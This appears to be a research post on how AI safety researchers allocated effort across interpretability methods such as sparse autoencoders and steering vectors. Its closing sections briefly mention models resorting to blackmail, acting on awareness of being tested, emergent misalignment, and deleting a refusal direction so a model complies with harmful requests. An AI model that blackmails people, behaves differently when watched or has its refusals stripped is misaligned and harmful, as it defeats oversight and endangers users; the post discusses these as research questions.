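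Zollman's model has gamblers choosing between two slot machines, one of which pays slightly better. Each gambler plays whichever machine looks better so far and sees some of the others' results. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can put the whole group off the better machine, and because nobody plays it again, they never discover the mistake. In his simulations, gamblers who saw only their neighbours' results settled on the better machine more often. Stubbornness also helped, but gamblers who were both stubborn and poorly informed might never agree.

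*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined these models and found that the benefit of sharing less depends heavily on the parameter values chosen. That benefit would therefore be a poor reason for alignment researchers to keep results to themselves. The more general point, that the members of a group should not all give up on an approach at once, doesn't depend on secrecy.

On this model, Redwood Research's silence may have had a benefit. If Redwood had published its discouraging results on interpretability in 2022, fewer people might have given sparse autoencoders a proper trial. But its warning about simple baselines would have made that trial shorter. It seems better to publish the evidence and have a few people continue anyway than to withhold it or have everyone stop.

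### How many people worked on each method

The best-known estimates come from a yearly list of AI safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* guessed that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers worked on sparse autoencoders. It gave 100 or more for mechanistic interpretability as a whole, 10 to 100 for approaches that start from high-level concepts, and 1,000 or more for RLHF and similar training. The 2023 edition put ambitious mechanistic interpretability at about 80, with a question mark, and activation steering at about 20. The 2025 edition estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The categories changed between editions, so these figures don't form a trend.

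These estimates are also very rough. The 2024 reviewers spent about an hour on each entry, used only public information and said they were specialists in almost none of it. Their categories overlap, and Neel Nanda, for example, appears under both mechanistic interpretability and sparse autoencoders. The RLHF entry covers the teams that finish a model's training at most large laboratories, many of whom would not call themselves safety researchers. That entry alone is twice as large as MATS's 2024 estimate of 500 technical safety researchers in total.

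Other counts have different faults. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations and their full-time staff, but one reader thought it missed dozens of organisations that do some safety work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted papers. It classed 39 per cent of the leading companies' relevant papers as work on better ways of using human feedback, particularly where people struggle to judge a model's work. An earlier version omitted some papers because of an error in the code. Companies also choose what to publish, so their papers may not reflect how their staff spend their time.

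Even so, the numbers are enough for a crude estimate of the effort spent. If 10 to 50 people worked on sparse autoencoders for the year and a half between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's announcement, they spent 15 to 75 person-years. At any one time they would have made up 2 to 10 per cent of MATS's 500 researchers, which is far from the case in which all 100 people choose method A.

The concentration was greater within interpretability. In July 2024, Nanda called sparse autoencoders "a really big deal in mech interp" in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*, a collection of researchers' remarks. A headcount can't show whether the field's most experienced people were crowding into one method.

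### What researchers could have learned sooner

The most direct evidence of waste comes from people who did the work. Google DeepMind's team took up sparse autoencoders because the method might turn any activation into something a person could read. The team later wrote that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether the method could do this. It had learned that the method still ran on very large models and that new designs reconstructed activations more accurately. But nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful, so greater accuracy didn't answer the question.

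The team believes it would have progressed much faster with practical tasks, which comes close to admitting waste as defined here. If everyone else learned as little in those six months, the loss was between 5 and 25 person-years. This estimate is an upper limit because other groups were asking other questions, and some were learning how to train sparse autoencoders.

The delay is harder to excuse for steering vectors. The obvious alternative was a well-written prompt, which needs no new tools, yet nobody ran a large comparison until AxBench. An earlier comparison might have come out differently, because prompting gained on steering as models improved. A careful test in 2023 would have lowered expectations somewhat, but it could not have shown how steering would compare with prompting in 2025.

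Late comparisons with baselines also create work for others, such as the teams that tested contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoder probes. Some of this work would have been necessary anyway, because a method's inventors shouldn't be the only ones to test it. But if the first papers had included strong baselines, critics could have started from a smaller claim.

### What could not have come much sooner

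A negative result means little if the implementation was poor. The early dictionaries for Pythia-70M damaged the model's predictions so badly that a failed test would have proved nothing about better dictionaries. Researchers first had to spend months getting the method to work properly. Outside researchers got good dictionaries for a capable model only when Gemma Scope appeared in 2024, and the main negative results followed within a year. DeepMind's team could have begun testing earlier because it was training the dictionaries itself.

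The work also trained people. Google DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers are good at changing a model's activations and at telling apart rival explanations of its behaviour, and that these skills transfer to other safety problems. As an example, it describes a MATS project on training data in which every example contains the same misleading cue. The fellows had to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they found they could remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

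Another pair of fellows used sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. Without looking for them, they found latents that seemed to track whether the model had any information about the person or thing in question. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts or answer simple questions with "I don't know".

The skills fellows gain while working on a failed method make up for some of the wasted effort, but not all of it. The same fellows would have learned a good deal from almost any well-run project, so this training counts in favor of sparse autoencoders only to the extent that it was better than what other projects would have provided.

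Much the same applies to linear probes. Comparisons with sparse autoencoders showed how well probes work, but testing probes directly would have taken far less effort than building sparse autoencoders first. It is less clear that anyone would have run such a test, because few people test an old method thoroughly until someone proposes a replacement.

Overall, trying sparse autoencoders looks like a reasonable bet, and the avoidable loss came from waiting to compare them with anything else.

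### What short timelines change

Google DeepMind particularly values research that produces useful results within two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in that time. Six months spent learning little would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that time.

Less time also changes the best way to divide people. In the worked example, if the 100 researchers have half as long and so get half as much done, the best split moves from 57–43 to 64–36. That split succeeds 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if everyone works on A. With a fifth of the time, the best split is 85–15, and its advantage over putting everyone on A falls below one percentage point. With a tenth, everyone should work on A, because there is too little time to make useful progress on the second method.

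This helps to explain why people who expect AGI soon have less patience with ambitious long-term research. But the calculation assumes that the 60 and 30 per cent are known. If the two figures should be reversed, concentrating on A is a serious mistake, and researchers have less time to notice it. Short timelines therefore make it more valuable to test each method quickly and with little effort. AI systems that do part of the research would weaken the case for concentrating on one method, since they add to the effort available and make it easier to pursue several at once.

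Google DeepMind's argument is only partly about timelines, since it thinks research with regular feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away. Where today's models offer only very poor tests of an idea, it usually recommends waiting for better models. That would leave little time for the research if the first models good enough for the test arrive shortly before the dangerous ones.

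### Ways to find out more cheaply

Comparing a method with a strong baseline at the start would have saved the most time in these cases. Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers, including its own, have a strong bias towards fancy techniques. If a method loses to the baseline early on, the result can show researchers where it is weak, and a small group may still be right to persist. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who went on defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. It is a problem, though, when a hundred people persist because nobody has run the comparison.

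Google DeepMind's team aims to limit individual projects to two weeks. Time limits are useful for such projects, but two weeks is too short to develop a new kind of dictionary for a large model. For a larger programme, a laboratory could set a date, perhaps six months ahead, by which the work must have helped with a task that outsiders care about. Google DeepMind suggests discussing the results at the deadline with someone outside the project, since the people doing the work can nearly always think of one more experiment.

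Making predictions in advance takes almost no effort. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then deleting that direction should make the model comply, and anyone can check. Google DeepMind recommends stating such predictions in terms that don't depend on the method. A latent's description that mentions tests is weak evidence that the latent tracks awareness of being tested. The evidence is stronger if a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team's own prediction for the harmful-requests test failed, but because it was specific, the team learned more from that failure than from months of better reconstruction scores.
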